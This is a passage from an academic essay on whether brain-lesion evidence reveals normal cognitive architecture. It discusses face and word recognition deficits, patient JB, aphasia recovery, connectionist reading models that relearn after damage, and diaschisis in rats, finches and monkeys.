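Fischer-Baum and Campana say that this kind of takeover does not threaten conclusions about components, because neither impaired function is new. But their own example suggests otherwise. Behrmann and Plaut inferred from the paired deficits that words and faces share mechanisms, which is a claim about functional architecture as well as location. If zero-sum takeover caused the pairing, that claim would be wrong. Such a takeover adds no component, but the effects of the damage are not local, because the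 damage also impairs a function that the lesion did not directly affect.

The two explanations predict different timing. If both hemispheres normally handle both kinds of image, a patient's face recognition should be slightly worse as soon as the left area is damaged. If reading has displaced faces, the face deficit should be absent at first and grow as reading recovers. A single test long after the stroke cannot distinguish the explanations, because both predict a deficit by then. Testing the same patients repeatedly from the first days after the stroke could distinguish them, and so could testing face recognition during electrical stimulation of the left area.

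Larger samples have changed the picture in another way. Rice, Kerry and colleagues (2021), in *Category-selective deficits are the exception and not the rule*, recruited 64 people because of where their strokes were and not because of their symptoms. All had strokes in the territory of the artery that supplies the back of the brain, at least nine months earlier. Rice and colleagues gave them matched tests of words, objects and faces and compared each person with 46 healthy people:

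- 22 patients had deficits in all three domains.
- 21 had no deficit in any.
- 15 had deficits in two.
- 6 had a deficit in words alone, and none had a deficit only in faces or only in objects.

This seems to support shared mechanisms, and Rice and colleagues interpret it that way, but there are two reasons for caution. First, one artery supplies all the areas concerned, so a large stroke will often damage several separate systems together. Consistent with this, the patients with purely word-related deficits tended to have smaller lesions. Second, healthy people scored almost alike on the word tests but varied much more on the face tests, so a small loss would be easier to detect for words, and some mild face deficits may have gone undetected.

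Neither account easily explains the six word-only cases. *Systematic evaluation of high-level visual deficits and lesions*, a further analysis of the project's patients, found that three of the six had damage only in the right hemisphere, and none of these three was left-handed. Behrmann and Plaut's theory implies that right-hemisphere damage should affect faces more than words. Zero-sum takeover could explain these patients only if the displaced face system had recovered fully at the expense of reading. The three may not have pure alexia, because their deficits were milder than those of the left-hemisphere cases and the analysis also linked poor word processing to a right-hemisphere area that other researchers associate with neglect of one side of a word.

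Some researchers still defend the double dissociation. Robotham and Starrfelt (2017), in *Face and Word Recognition Can Be Selectively Affected by Brain Injury*, argue that selective deficits do occur, rejecting the suggestion that sensitive enough tests would always uncover a second deficit. Burns, Bennetts and colleagues (2017), in *Intact word processing in developmental prosopagnosia*, used seven tests and found intact word processing in people who have severe trouble with faces without any brain injury. These people are useful here because they had no stroke to trigger a takeover, but they grew up with the disorder, so using them as evidence about the normal system requires the stronger assumption of residual normality.

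### JB and the remains of verbal memory

The most direct attempt to check whether a patient uses what remains of the normal system involved JB, a secretary who had a tumour removed from the left side of her brain at 24. She was severely aphasic at first but recovered almost completely. Her one lasting problem was remembering what she had just heard. She could repeat only three or four digits in order, even decades later.

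The standard explanation is the phonological loop, a model in which people keep a telephone number in mind using two components. One stores the sounds for a few seconds, and the other refreshes them by silent speech. JB seemed to have lost the store and kept the silent speech. But her behaviour alone could not show whether she was using the normal silent-speech system or a substitute.

Paulesu, Shallice and colleagues (2017), in *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory*, measured blood flow in JB's brain during a task that relies mainly on silent speech. She had to pick out letters on a screen whose names rhymed with "B". In a comparison task she judged whether unfamiliar shapes looked alike, which let the researchers subtract the effect of looking and matching. She was right on 77% of the rhyming trials, and on 90% by the last two blocks, compared with 98% for healthy people.

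In healthy people, the rhyming task strongly activates Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe. It also strongly activated Broca's area in JB, more than any other region. Her damaged area, at the junction of the left temporal and parietal lobes, showed no activity. Previous scans of healthy people had placed the store at that junction. Paulesu and colleagues conclude that the subtraction logic works, "at least in the domain of phonological short-term memory".

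JB also showed activity in the right-hemisphere counterparts of both language areas, which the younger control subjects had not shown as a group. Paulesu and colleagues therefore scanned 14 healthy people closer to her age, using a different scanning technique. As a group they showed no significant activity on the right, but seven of them individually activated the counterpart of Broca's area and six the counterpart of the damaged junction. Such activity is therefore not proof of reorganisation. JB may have shown it before the operation too, but nobody had scanned her then.

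Paulesu and colleagues also consider whether she was using a small memory store in the right hemisphere that healthy people have but hardly need. Zaidel had attributed a span of about three items to the isolated right hemisphere of some split-brain patients, whose surgeons had cut the connections between the two halves of the brain. These patients' brains may have reorganised after early damage, however, so the same doubt applies to using them as evidence of what a normal right hemisphere can do. Coltheart's account of deep dyslexia has a similar problem where it relies on such patients.

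The evidence from JB is good but narrow. The test could have gone against subtraction, for example if Broca's area had been inactive and some unrelated region had been active instead. Activity in the normal place makes it likely that the normal process was running there but does not prove it, just as activity in an unusual place does not prove that the process was unusual. The experiment also tested the part of language that never recovered. JB's lesion extended into areas that probably deal with word meaning, and at first she could not use language properly. Paulesu and colleagues accept that other regions must now support the skills she regained. JB is therefore a case of subtraction for short-term memory, but other regions have quite possibly taken over much of the rest of her language.

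They speculate that the phonological system becomes fixed early in life, as adults' difficulty learning the sounds of a second language might indicate. This leads to a useful prediction that no patient with damage in the critical area should regain verbal short-term memory while other language problems remain.

### Recovery from aphasia in recent studies

Research since 2020 has made large-scale takeover look less common than earlier scans suggested. Wilson and Schneck (2020), in *Neuroplasticity in Post-Stroke Aphasia*, reviewed 86 imaging studies and found widespread weaknesses. Patients find language tasks harder than healthy people do, so extra activity may reflect effort or mistakes. Many comparison tasks do not isolate language even in healthy people. Many studies also tested large numbers of brain locations without properly correcting for chance findings.

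In *Independent contributions of language activations in left and right temporal cortex*, Schneck, Levy and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid these problems. They scanned 70 people with aphasia and 45 without, using a language task whose difficulty adjusted to each person's performance. They also used each patient's lesion to estimate how severe the aphasia should be, so they could test whether brain activity improved the prediction.

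Activity in the back part of the left temporal lobe was most strongly related to language ability in people with aphasia. They had less of it than healthy people, and those with more had better language. Activity in the matching part of the right temporal lobe made a smaller, independent contribution. That region was also less active than in healthy people, which one would not expect if it had taken on extra work. Schneck and colleagues suspect that the distant lesion impaired its function. They found no support for the idea that patients compensate by recruiting the right frontal lobe, tissue around the lesion, or the general-purpose areas that respond to many kinds of difficult tasks.

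The pattern fits people recovering language mainly through what remains of the normal system, including a modest contribution from the right hemisphere that was probably there before the stroke. It does not establish this, because Schneck and colleagues tested each person at one stage of recovery and had no scans from before the stroke. They also excluded people when there was strong evidence that their language depended on the right hemisphere, which may have removed some of the likeliest cases of that hemisphere taking over.

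Hillis (2025), in *Neural Bases of Language Recovery After Stroke Can Only Be Fully Understood*, doubts that averages across patients can reveal how recovery works. She reports that group studies reach conflicting conclusions and that patients with similar lesions differ. One month after a stroke deep in the left hemisphere, one patient named pictures using mainly the right-hemisphere counterparts of the language areas, but at three months the left-hemisphere areas were active again. A single scan at one month would have suggested that naming had moved to the right hemisphere. In two other patients, doctors restored the blood supply to tissue around the stroke, and that tissue became active again during a language task. This kind of recovery falls outside Fischer-Baum and Campana's list because the tissue was never permanently lost.

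Hillis's objection applies less to Schneck and colleagues than to most group studies, because they correlated activity with outcomes across people instead of reporting only an average map. Hillis accepts that such correlations can be informative, though perhaps only for patients with similar lesions at a similar stage. She also thinks that what researchers call reorganisation may often be heavier use of existing networks, which is simple subtraction in Fischer-Baum and Campana's terms.

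### The argument from success

The evidence above supports a limited version of Fischer-Baum and Campana's argument that the method's successes make new functions unlikely. Nobody has shown that any of these patients has a kind of process that healthy people lack, and the most careful studies mostly find a reduced form of the normal system.

However, the successes come from a selected group of patients. Researchers who publish single cases look for clean and stable deficits, and only 6 of the 64 people in the study by Rice and colleagues had a deficit in one domain alone. People who regain an ability drop out of the evidence about it, although they are the most likely to have learned a new way of doing it. Researchers can follow relearning step by step in damaged network models, but in patients they usually see only the result. Agreement between patients and healthy people may therefore be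 a good guide to abilities that stay lost, such as JB's verbal memory, and a much weaker guide to abilities that return.

Agreement between independent methods can also mislead. For years, scans of healthy people and studies of single patients both pointed to a word system on the left and a face system on the right. That conclusion is now disputed, mainly over whether the two systems are separate. Zero-sum takeover is one possible reason for the dispute, so locality could have failed unnoticed, whether the original inference seems to have succeeded or been refuted.

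New ways of doing a task can be orderly, so Caramazza's point that deficits are orderly does not rule them out. Letter-by-letter reading, for example, appears in patient after patient with damage in the same place, and reading time increases so regularly with each extra letter that clinicians use the pattern for diagnosis. Normal readers do not read this way. Patients come to do so because they have the same problem and the same remaining abilities for solving it.

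## Lesioned network models that relearn

A researcher can test a network model of reading before damaging it and inspect it afterwards, which nobody could do with M.P. Each connection between units in these connectionist models has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit drives the next. In a typical reading model, one layer of units represents letters, another represents sounds or meanings, and a layer of hidden units sits between them.

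Training begins with random weights. A program presents each word's spelling, compares the network's output with the right answer, and adjusts every weight a little to reduce the error. It usually does this by backpropagation, which works backwards from the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. One pass through all the words is an epoch, and training may take a thousand epochs. Once the network reads well, the researcher damages it, for example by setting some weights to zero, and tests it on the kinds of words and nonwords that psychologists give to patients. Lesions of the same size can destroy different connections, so researchers repeat each lesion many times and average the scores.

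With a lesioned network, the researcher knows both the normal system (M in Caramazza's notation) and the lesion (L). Someone who saw only the damaged network's errors could infer a normal system, as a neuropsychologist would, and then check it against M.

### Hinton and Shallice's damaged network

People with deep dyslexia make both errors of meaning and visual errors when they read, and they read concrete words better than abstract ones. Plaut and Shallice (1993) note in *Deep Dyslexia* that little was understood about why such varied symptoms occur together in nearly every known patient. It would be a remarkable coincidence if each symptom came from a separate lesion.

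In *Lesioning an 'attractor' network* (1991), Hinton and Shallice trained a network to produce a word's meaning from its spelling, then damaged it by cutting connections, removing units or adding random noise to the units' activity. The damaged network sometimes gave the meaning of a related word that looked quite different, and often gave the meaning of a word similar in both meaning and appearance. After severe damage, it could still identify a word's category when it could no longer identify the word.

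This happened wherever they damaged the network. Even damage near the output, where the network represents meaning, sometimes caused purely visual errors. A theorist who assigned each kind of error to its own component would have looked for a fault in visual processing and found none.

The network reaches an answer by circulating activity until it settles into a stable state, called an attractor. Each word has its own attractor, and words with related meanings have nearby attractors. Words with similar spellings tend to start the network in similar states. Damage distorts the regions around the attractors, so the network can settle into a neighbouring word's attractor instead. Plaut and Shallice found the same kinds of errors whether they cut connections, removed units or added noise to the weights.

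These experiments were consistent with subtractivity because the network did not change after the lesion. The same is true of most early models of brain damage. But psychologists usually wait for patients to stabilise before testing them, so modellers were comparing newly damaged networks with people who had had months to recover.

### One reading network before and after retraining

Welbourne and Lambon Ralph (2006), in *Phonological and Surface Dyslexia in a Single PDP Model of Reading*, argue that a patient's performance results from both the damage and the relearning that follows. They reason that if the brain's abilities depend on a precise pattern of connection strengths, the connections that survive an injury are unlikely to have the best strengths for working without the others, and further learning will adjust them.

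They had first tried this idea a year earlier on a network with a single pathway from spelling to sound. It had 105 units for letters and letter groups, 100 hidden units and 61 units for sounds. They trained it on 2,998 one-syllable words, giving common words more influence on the weights, and repeated the training ten times from different random weights. After 1,000 epochs, the network read nearly every word correctly, apart from those with two pronunciations. It also read 97% of the nonwords correctly, slightly more than people do.

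Damage without retraining reproduced surface dyslexia poorly. Accuracy fell for all kinds of words, somewhat more for rare exception words, and few of the errors were regularisations like M.P.'s.

The researchers then trained the damaged networks for another 600 epochs on the same words. After a lesion that removed 60% of the hidden units, the network at first read less than 10% of any kind of item correctly. Within 90 epochs it had recovered to about 80% on everything except rare exception words. These stood at about 45% and improved slowly, reaching 88% by the end. Larger lesions left a lasting deficit, as the scores after retraining show:

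| Items | Intact network | 75% of hidden units removed | 85% of hidden units removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common regular words | about 100% | about 100% | 92% |
| Common exception words | about 100% | about 100% | 78% |
| Rare regular words | about 100% | 95% | about 60% |
| Rare exception words | about 100% | about 50% | 24% |
| Nonwords | 97% | 85% | about 60% |

Just after the 85% lesion, the network read nothing correctly, so the entire pattern in the last column emerged during retraining. In some simulations, regularisations rose from under 10% to over 80% of errors on exception words.

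Retraining widens the gap because all the words must share the few remaining units. Each correction to "hint", "mint" or "print" moves the network towards the same vowel sound, which also helps it pronounce "rint", which it has never seen. Corrections to "pint" move it the other way, and there are fewer of them. An intact network has enough hidden units to learn both pronunciations, but a damaged one improves fastest by learning what most words have in common. A slight disadvantage for rare exceptions just after the damage therefore becomes severe.

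After the 75% lesion, the network read 50% of rare exception words and 85% of nonwords, a milder form of M.P.'s pattern. The network had never had separate whole-word and letter-to-sound routes, but a dual-route theorist who saw only these scores would infer that it had lost the first and kept the second. The researchers added no units or connections, so the first of the three claims holds. The third fails because the surviving connections no longer have their original weights. The scores depend as much on what the damaged network learned as on what the original one was like.

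A single large lesion resembles a stroke, but many patients with the purest surface dyslexia have semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of meanings. A simulation imitated this gradual loss by removing 1% of the connections into the hidden layer, training the network for 20 epochs, and repeating. When 70% of these connections were gone, the network read 96% of common words but only 25% of rare exceptions. When it lost 70% at once and was then retrained, it read 100% of common words and 45% of rare exceptions. With gradual damage, the network never had time to settle before the next loss, and rare exceptions need the most time.

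A last experiment bears on the dispute about children's disorders. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith had found that damaging a network before training produced larger dissociations than damaging it afterwards. In the reading network, this difference almost disappeared when networks damaged after training could relearn. Networks damaged at the start and trained for 1,800 epochs scored nearly the same as networks trained for 1,000 epochs, damaged, and trained for 800 more. If recovering adults resemble these networks, inferring their normal system requires an assumption close to residual normality. But the experiment covered only reading, and adults may relearn less readily in other domains.

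Most ablation experiments on language models correspond to the stage before retraining, because researchers hold the weights fixed and measure the effect immediately. Their results can still mislead, since later layers may compensate without any learning. If engineers remove part of a model and then train the rest further, a sharp deficit in the final version could come largely from the extra training, and a component that was important in the original model could look unnecessary because the rest of the model had learned to replace it.

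### Which reading disorders need relearning

The single-pathway network could imitate M.P. but not W.B., who had trouble reading nonwords, a condition called phonological dyslexia. A network with only a route from spelling to sound cannot read words well if it cannot read nonwords, so it would need a second source of pronunciations to imitate W.B.

In the triangle model, word meaning is the second source. According to *Do You Read How I Read?*, the two sources come to divide the labour during training, with rare exceptions increasingly read through meaning rather than the direct pathway. In 2006, Welbourne and Lambon Ralph encouraged this division by leaving out many of the direct pathway's connections, so that it could not easily read everything alone. In place of a real pathway through meaning, they added an input that pushed the sound units towards the right answer, more strongly for common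 words and words that are easy to picture. For nonwords this input was random.

The network with two pathways showed surface dyslexia without relearning. When the researchers weakened the input from meaning and made it noisier, accuracy on rare exception words fell to 53%, while accuracy on nonwords and regular words stayed between 95% and 98%. About 79% of the errors on exception words were regularisations. Relearning can produce surface dyslexia in a network with one pathway, but the researchers think most patients resemble the network with two, since nearly all the classic cases have trouble with meaning.

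The case for relearning is stronger in phonological dyslexia. Welbourne and Lambon Ralph say that nobody had produced acquired phonological dyslexia in a network that learns, because damage tends to harm every task to a similar degree. They cut connections in the direct pathway, added noise to its hidden units, and retrained the network for 200 epochs. After the mildest of three levels of damage, it read 83% to 97% of words, depending on the kind, but only 47% of nonwords. After the most severe, it read 20% to 40% of words and no nonwords. The network read words that are easy to picture more accurately than abstract ones, as did most of the patients.

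None of the three levels matches W.B., who read words better than a network that read so few nonwords could. The researchers say the recovery period widened the gap between words and nonwords, but they report scores only after recovery, so readers cannot tell how large the gap was before.

The network also read regular words better than exception words, by 16 percentage points on average. The researchers had not expected this, and psychologists had not traditionally associated the difference with phonological dyslexia. When the researchers went back to two published groups of patients, they found the same difference in 9 out of 10 people in one group and 10 out of 12 in the other, with averages of 5 and 14 points. Predicting this overlooked pattern makes the model more convincing than if it had fit only the results its designers had in mind.

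By 2011 the group had replaced the artificial input with a pathway that computed meaning from spelling. They now used relearning to explain three disorders. After sudden damage to its sound system and a period of recovery, the model's reading matched that of 12 people with phonological dyslexia. When this damage was very severe, the model also showed some symptoms of deep dyslexia, including errors of meaning. After gradual damage to meaning, interspersed with recovery, its reading matched 100 observations of people with semantic dementia. At its closest to the patient K.T., one of the purest known cases of surface dyslexia, the model read 30% of rare exception words and all the nonwords correctly, and 80% of its errors followed the pronunciation of similar words. K.T.'s figures were 26%, 100% and 85%.

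During recovery, the balance between the two pathways shifted in every simulation. This is the learned equivalent of RV's change of "ecological balance". Both pathways existed before the damage, but their relative contributions changed. A researcher who treats a recovered patient's scores as a direct measure of what one normal pathway can do will therefore get the wrong answer, even if the normal system has both pathways.

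### Severed connections and added noise

Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, list five common ways to simulate damage: cutting a proportion of connections, removing units, adding noise to the weights, adding noise to the units' activity, and multiplying all the weights by a fraction below one. Researchers had usually assumed that the choice of method made little difference, as Plaut and Shallice's results suggested.

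Lambon Ralph and colleagues used the choice between cutting connections and adding noise to the weights to explain a difference between two diseases. People with semantic dementia tend to lose knowledge of all kinds of things. Herpes simplex encephalitis, a brain infection that damages similar areas, often harms knowledge of living things more than knowledge of artefacts such as tools. In a network that links names, descriptions and appearances through a central hub, cutting connections reduced naming in both categories about equally, while noise harmed naming of animals more. The researchers concluded that semantic dementia weakens knowledge, while encephalitis distorts it. Distortion would affect animals more because they share so many features that a small change to the representation of one can turn it into that of another.

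Guest and colleagues trained the same kind of network on two sets of 48 items. One came with a published version of the model, and they generated the other from a statistical template in the original description. In both sets, animals resembled each other more than they resembled artefacts, as the theory requires. The first set reproduced the earlier results. With the second, noise still impaired performance on animals more, by a smaller margin, but cutting connections impaired performance on artefacts more. Multiplying the weights by a fraction harmed animals more with the first set and artefacts more with the second. Twenty versions of the second set gave the same results.

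They trace the difference to the items. In the first set, birds averaged 42 features and tools 25; in the second, birds averaged 36 and tools 24. The birds and mammals in the second set were also slightly less alike. Neither set was the one that Lambon Ralph and colleagues had used, so the replication does not overturn their simulations. But it undermines the inference from a kind of damage to a disease, because a deficit that seems to identify the damage may depend on what the network learned beforehand. Lambon Ralph's group has since proposed instead that the diseases damage different pathways and that patients relearn selectively.

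In a second model, of routine action sequences, all the methods except multiplying the weights had the same effect. Guest and colleagues therefore advise modellers to check whether the method matters.

The methods also differ in how well they fit the idea of subtraction. Cutting a connection removes something, but many connections in these networks are inhibitory, and losing one can make a unit more active. Adding noise to the weights can strengthen a connection that was close to zero, in effect giving the network a link it hardly had before. A modeller who adds noise has therefore relaxed the first of the three claims before any relearning begins.

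What the network relearns also depends on the method. Welbourne and Lambon Ralph think noise was essential to their model's phonological dyslexia. They expect that without noise, the direct pathway would have recovered by relying on the regularities of English spelling, which would have restored much of the model's nonword reading.

### Whether patients relearn as networks do

Fischer-Baum and Campana argue that some work, including these simulations, is too quick to infer a reorganised mind from a reorganised brain. The objection applies better to brain scans than to a model whose performance researchers can measure at every stage. It still has some merit, because the retrained single-pathway network converts spelling to sound in one pass through one hidden layer, as it did before, and so has arguably not acquired a new kind of function. But the inference to two routes is wrong anyway, so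 a patient could mislead researchers without violating the condition that Fischer-Baum and Campana regard as decisive.

A more serious doubt is whether the relearning is realistic. Backpropagation adjusts the network's weights using the correct pronunciation of every word. A patient who reads alone gets no such correction, and someone with M.P.'s poor comprehension may not notice that she has misread a word. The network also gets a lot of practice. It had 600 epochs to recover after 1,000 to learn, whereas adults with decades of reading experience make most of their recovery in the first few months after a stroke. Welbourne and Lambon Ralph answer that a slower rate would not change the results much. Their account would be undermined only if patients did not relearn at all, or if they relearned from a very different mix of words. But slower learning could still leave a patient at an early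 point on the recovery curve, where the network's scores are different.

A resemblance between model and patient at the end of recovery cannot settle whether relearning explains the patient's performance. Dual-route theorists have simulated the same 100 observations of semantic dementia without learning, by varying the damage to parts of both routes. The network modellers dispute that this fits the data better, but it shows that a model without relearning can at least compete with theirs. Differences between people before they fall ill are another possible explanation. Some patients with semantic dementia read well despite a profound loss of meaning. Plaut has used a connectionist model to examine whether individual differences could account for five patients, some of whom had deficits in both meaning and reading and some in only one.

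The course of recovery is a better test. The single-pathway network predicts that patients will at first read all kinds of words badly, then recover less on rare exceptions than on other words, with regularisations making up a growing share of their errors. If the lesion alone caused the deficit, rare exceptions should be worse from the start. Few researchers have given patients detailed reading tests in the first weeks, so this prediction remains largely untested.

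Another prediction about relearning has better support. Researchers lesioned Hinton and Shallice's network, retrained it on part of its vocabulary, and found, surprisingly, that practice on words with meanings unusual for their category helped the untrained words more than practice on typical ones did. In 2003 Kiran and Thompson reported supporting evidence from treating naming problems in people with aphasia. The result concerns meaning rather than reading aloud, but it suggests that at least one feature of relearning in networks carries over to people.

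In *Using computational, parallel distributed processing networks to model rehabilitation in patients*, Welbourne and Lambon Ralph extended their dyslexia model to make predictions about therapy. In 2022, Madden and Graves proposed simulating the full range of reading impairments and comparing therapies on each. Such a programme would test the model's relearning, because the model would have to predict which therapy helps a particular patient before anyone has tried it.

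## Effects of damage on distant, undamaged areas

Damage can immediately change healthy parts of the brain by cutting off signals they normally receive, whereas relearning changes a damaged system gradually, through practice. RV's scans showed low activity in tissue far from his lesion, which suggested such an effect. In animals, researchers can choose which area to disable, record from the areas connected to it, and test the same animal before and after.

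### Diaschisis

A neuron fires when its inputs raise its voltage to a threshold. If one area constantly sends excitatory signals to another, destroying the first can leave neurons in the second too far below threshold to respond as usual, although they are unharmed. The neurologist Constantin von Monakow used the term diaschisis for this sudden loss of function in areas that are connected to a lesion but structurally intact. According to *A Discussion of a Case of Paradoxical Ipsilateral Hemiparesis*, he discussed the idea in 1897, used the term from 1902 and finalized his account in 1914. He thought that function returned passively as the diaschisis wore off. A patient may therefore improve soon after a stroke without relearning anything or shifting functions to other areas.

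The first brain-imaging studies of diaschisis, in the late 1970s, only partly confirmed that it matters to patients' symptoms, according to *Diaschisis* (2014). *Mapping the Landscape of Diaschisis in Traumatic Brain Injury* describes a well-documented form in which damage to one side of the brain above the cerebellum can reduce blood flow and energy use in the opposite half of the cerebellum. Scans of blood flow or energy use can show that a distant area has become less active, but not whether it works any worse. To find that out, researchers have to record the area's activity during a behaviour that depends on it.

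### A lever-pressing skill in rats

In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice, usually 700 milliseconds apart, for water. Each rat settled on its own precise sequence of paw movements. Earlier work had shown that rats need the motor cortex, an area involved in controlling movement, to learn this task, but keep the skill if a lesion later destroys the area.

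Otchy and colleagues injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily suppresses neurons, into the motor cortex opposite the preferred paw in five trained rats. They counted a trial as successful if the interval between presses was within 20% of the target. The rats succeeded much less often than after injections of salt solution (P = 0.0002), and their paw movements lost their usual form. Two rats that received larger doses made only a few single presses and earned no rewards. Yet the drug probably reached less tissue than the lesions had destroyed, since much larger volumes of muscimol had affected roughly 4 to 14 cubic millimetres in earlier studies, while the lesions exceeded 23.

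Stimulating the area also impaired performance. In five other rats, Otchy and colleagues made neurons in the motor cortex sensitive to light. On some trials, they switched on a light for one second after the first press, and success fell again (P = 0.00003). Even 50 milliseconds of light impaired performance in the three rats tested with it (P = 0.01).

The comparison with lesions began by accident, according to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*. Bence Ölveczky, who led the research, damaged one rat's motor cortex while injecting the drug and decided to destroy the area with a toxin. Ten days later, with no practice since, the rat could still press the lever correctly. The group scores for lesioned rats come from the second week of retraining, so the evidence against relearning comes from first sessions after the lesion, like this one.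 Nobody recorded from the deeper areas that receive signals from the rats' motor cortex, so the experiment shows that lesions and brief silencing have different effects but doesn't explain why.

### Birdsong without Nif

To find the cause, the researchers studied the zebra finch, whose song circuits are much better mapped. An adult male sings one learned courtship song with little variation. A cluster of neurons called HVC is thought to generate the song's timing, and a smaller cluster called Nif sends HVC excitatory signals.

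Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds. The birds began to sing again two days later, and their songs did not differ significantly from their songs before the damage (P = 0.14). When they instead silenced Nif with muscimol in five birds, the birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs had lost their structure and resembled the babbling of young birds, or the songs of adults without HVC.

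The drug probably didn't disrupt the song by leaking into HVC, because injections above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, and a third of the usual dose was just as disruptive in the two birds that received it. The result does conflict with an earlier attempt by other researchers to silence Nif in adult birds, which found no obvious effect on song. Otchy and colleagues consider that earlier result tentative, partly because the volumes of drug were uncertain.

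Surgery usually stops birds singing for a day or two, which hides the first effects of a lesion. The researchers therefore implanted electrodes in 11 birds in advance and later destroyed Nif on one side with an electric current, while recording from HVC on the same side. The current destroyed more than 80% of Nif in four birds, which supplied the main results:

| Measure | Just after the lesion | Recovery |
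|---|---|---|
| HVC activity when the bird is not singing | Much lower | Time constant of 3.4 hours |
| Structure of the song | Some songs badly degraded | Normal by the second day |
| Pattern of HVC activity during song | Very different from before | Normal by the third day |
| Tempo of the song | Slower | Significantly slow for four days |

Across all 11 birds, the more of Nif the current had destroyed, the less HVC's activity resembled its earlier pattern (correlation −0.91). This suggests that the loss of Nif caused the change, rather than the shock of the current. Recovery was not quite complete, as the birds that had lost Nif on both sides still sang significantly more slowly a week later.

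A computer model shows how HVC could recover without a replacement for Nif. It represents HVC as a chain of 80 groups of 15 neurons, each group exciting the next, with a little extra input from Nif. The model's published parameters imply that Nif raises a neuron's voltage by only about 1 millivolt on average, while a neuron at rest is 10 millivolts below its firing threshold. Removing this input still makes activity travel more slowly down the chain and often stop before the end. A neuron that stays silent during a simulated song then lowers its threshold by a thousandth of a millivolt, and one that fires too much raises it. Over thousands of simulated songs, activity travels faster and stops early less often.

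This is homeostatic regulation, in which neurons adjust their sensitivity to keep their activity within a normal range. The model also predicted the slower tempo and unfinished songs that the researchers then found in the birds. The researchers say they cannot exclude other mechanisms.

### Too much credit and too little

Someone who silenced the songbird brain area Nif but didn't test the bird after recovery would conclude that Nif helps to produce the song's structure, when its loss had mainly disabled another area, HVC. Brief silencing can overstate an area's role, while testing after recovery can understate it because another area may have taken over its work. An ablated neural network with fixed weights resembles a newly silenced brain.

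In the finches, HVC was undamaged but did not work as before until a few days after the lesion. The second and third claims within transparency, that the change stays local and that the surviving parts work as before, were therefore false at first and roughly true later. Researchers who study patients usually worry about testing them too late, but this delayed recovery is a reason to wait. The best time to test a patient would be after diaschisis has worn off but before much relearning, though there may be no such time because diaschisis and relearning can overlap.

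The same disagreement appears in studies of hearing. Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022), in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, collected experiments on the auditory cortex. In rodents, permanent lesions caused little or no difficulty in telling tones of different pitch apart, while temporary silencing caused mild to severe difficulty. The experiments also differed in method and in how much tissue they affected, so time since the damage may not explain the whole difference.

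Permanent lesions can also make an area seem to have functions it lacks. After surgeons remove the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, by suction, monkeys have trouble learning that a different object is now rewarded. *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) describes experiments in which Rudebeck and colleagues instead destroyed the area with a toxin that kills neurons but spares the nerve fibres passing through, and the monkeys did not have this deficit. Removing a small strip of tissue to cut the fibres did cause the deficit. The fibres supply other parts of the prefrontal cortex, so the original lesions had disconnected areas they did not touch. Waiting would not solve this problem, because cut fibres do not recover the way HVC did.

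### Two routes for moving the eyes

The frontal eye field in the cortex and the superior colliculus in the midbrain both help produce saccades, the rapid eye movements that people make several times a second. Each has its own connection to the brainstem circuits that drive the eyes, and electrically stimulating either one produces a saccade.

Lesion studies suggested that either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus could generate saccades without the other. *Saccade-related activity in the prefrontal cortex* describes experiments by Schiller and colleagues in which monkeys that lost the frontal eye field had only temporary problems with eye movements, while those that lost both structures had severe problems and hardly recovered. *Using perturbations to identify the brain circuits underlying active vision* reports that lesions of the colliculus alone had surprisingly little effect,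 mainly a lasting delay before each saccade.

Temporary inactivation gave a different result. Bell and Bultitude describe an experiment that silenced the colliculus and then stimulated the frontal eye field. If the routes were independent, the stimulation should still have produced normal saccades. In about half the cases it produced none, and in the rest the eyes' landing points were unusually variable. *Dynamic control of eye-head gaze shifts by a spiking neural network model* reports that large injections of muscimol into the colliculus on both sides abolished saccades to visual targets.

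Bell and Bultitude conclude that one structure can compensate for the other, but only after a delay. Off-target effects could also contribute, because the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus interact. In *Frontal Eye Field Inactivation Reduces Saccade Preparation in the Superior Colliculus* (2018), Dash, Peel and colleagues cooled the frontal eye field in two monkeys and found that less activity than normal built up in the colliculus before a saccade.

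However, the colliculus probably does more than keep other areas active. Its neurons form a map of possible eye movements, and silencing a small part of the map makes the eyes land away from the targets that part represents. Silencing Nif made the whole song collapse, a general failure that would more naturally result from silencing an area that only keeps another one active. The form of the errors can therefore be informative even when their severity is misleading.

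Bell and Bultitude cite work by Van der Stigchel and colleagues that found opposite effects in people. Patients with permanent damage to the frontal eye field were worse at suppressing unwanted eye movements, while magnetic stimulation intended to disrupt the same area in healthy people improved this ability. Exaggerating or understating the size of an effect cannot explain a difference in its direction.

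### Instructive and permissive roles

Otchy and colleagues propose distinguishing permissive areas from instructive ones, a distinction already common in genetics. A behaviour needs a permissive area to be active while it happens, but gets no essential information from that area. An instructive area supplies information or computation that the rest of the system cannot get elsewhere. Nif appears to be permissive for adult song, since HVC needs Nif's input to work normally but can produce the song's pattern without it.

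The same area can play different roles in different behaviours. Nif supplies auditory information that young birds need to learn to imitate a song. The motor cortex may be instructive while a rat learns the lever sequence and permissive once it has learned it. Researchers suspect it guides learning in deeper structures such as the striatum. *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum* reports that lesions to the part of the striatum that receives signals from the motor cortex also prevented learning. None of the lesioned rats reached the required standard in 30,000 trials.

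One proposed test compares permanent and temporary inactivation, and classes an area as permissive if the behaviour recovers after a permanent lesion. Slonina and colleagues object that the behaviour could also recover after damage to an instructive area, because other circuits could take over its role. The crossed-lesion technique, which Bell and Bultitude describe, can show whether a behaviour needs two areas to communicate. Researchers destroy one area in the left hemisphere and the other in the right, then cut the connections between the hemispheres. If the behaviour fails only after the cut, it depends on the link between the areas. But it would fail whether that link carried information or only steady excitation.

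### Whether another area has taken over

The birds' recovery is hard to reconcile with the objection that Nif and the motor cortex did instruct these skills and that other areas took over after the lesions. The birds' old songs returned in two days, and after the one-sided lesions HVC regained its earlier pattern of activity, so a replacement for Nif would have had to supply nearly the same signals within days.

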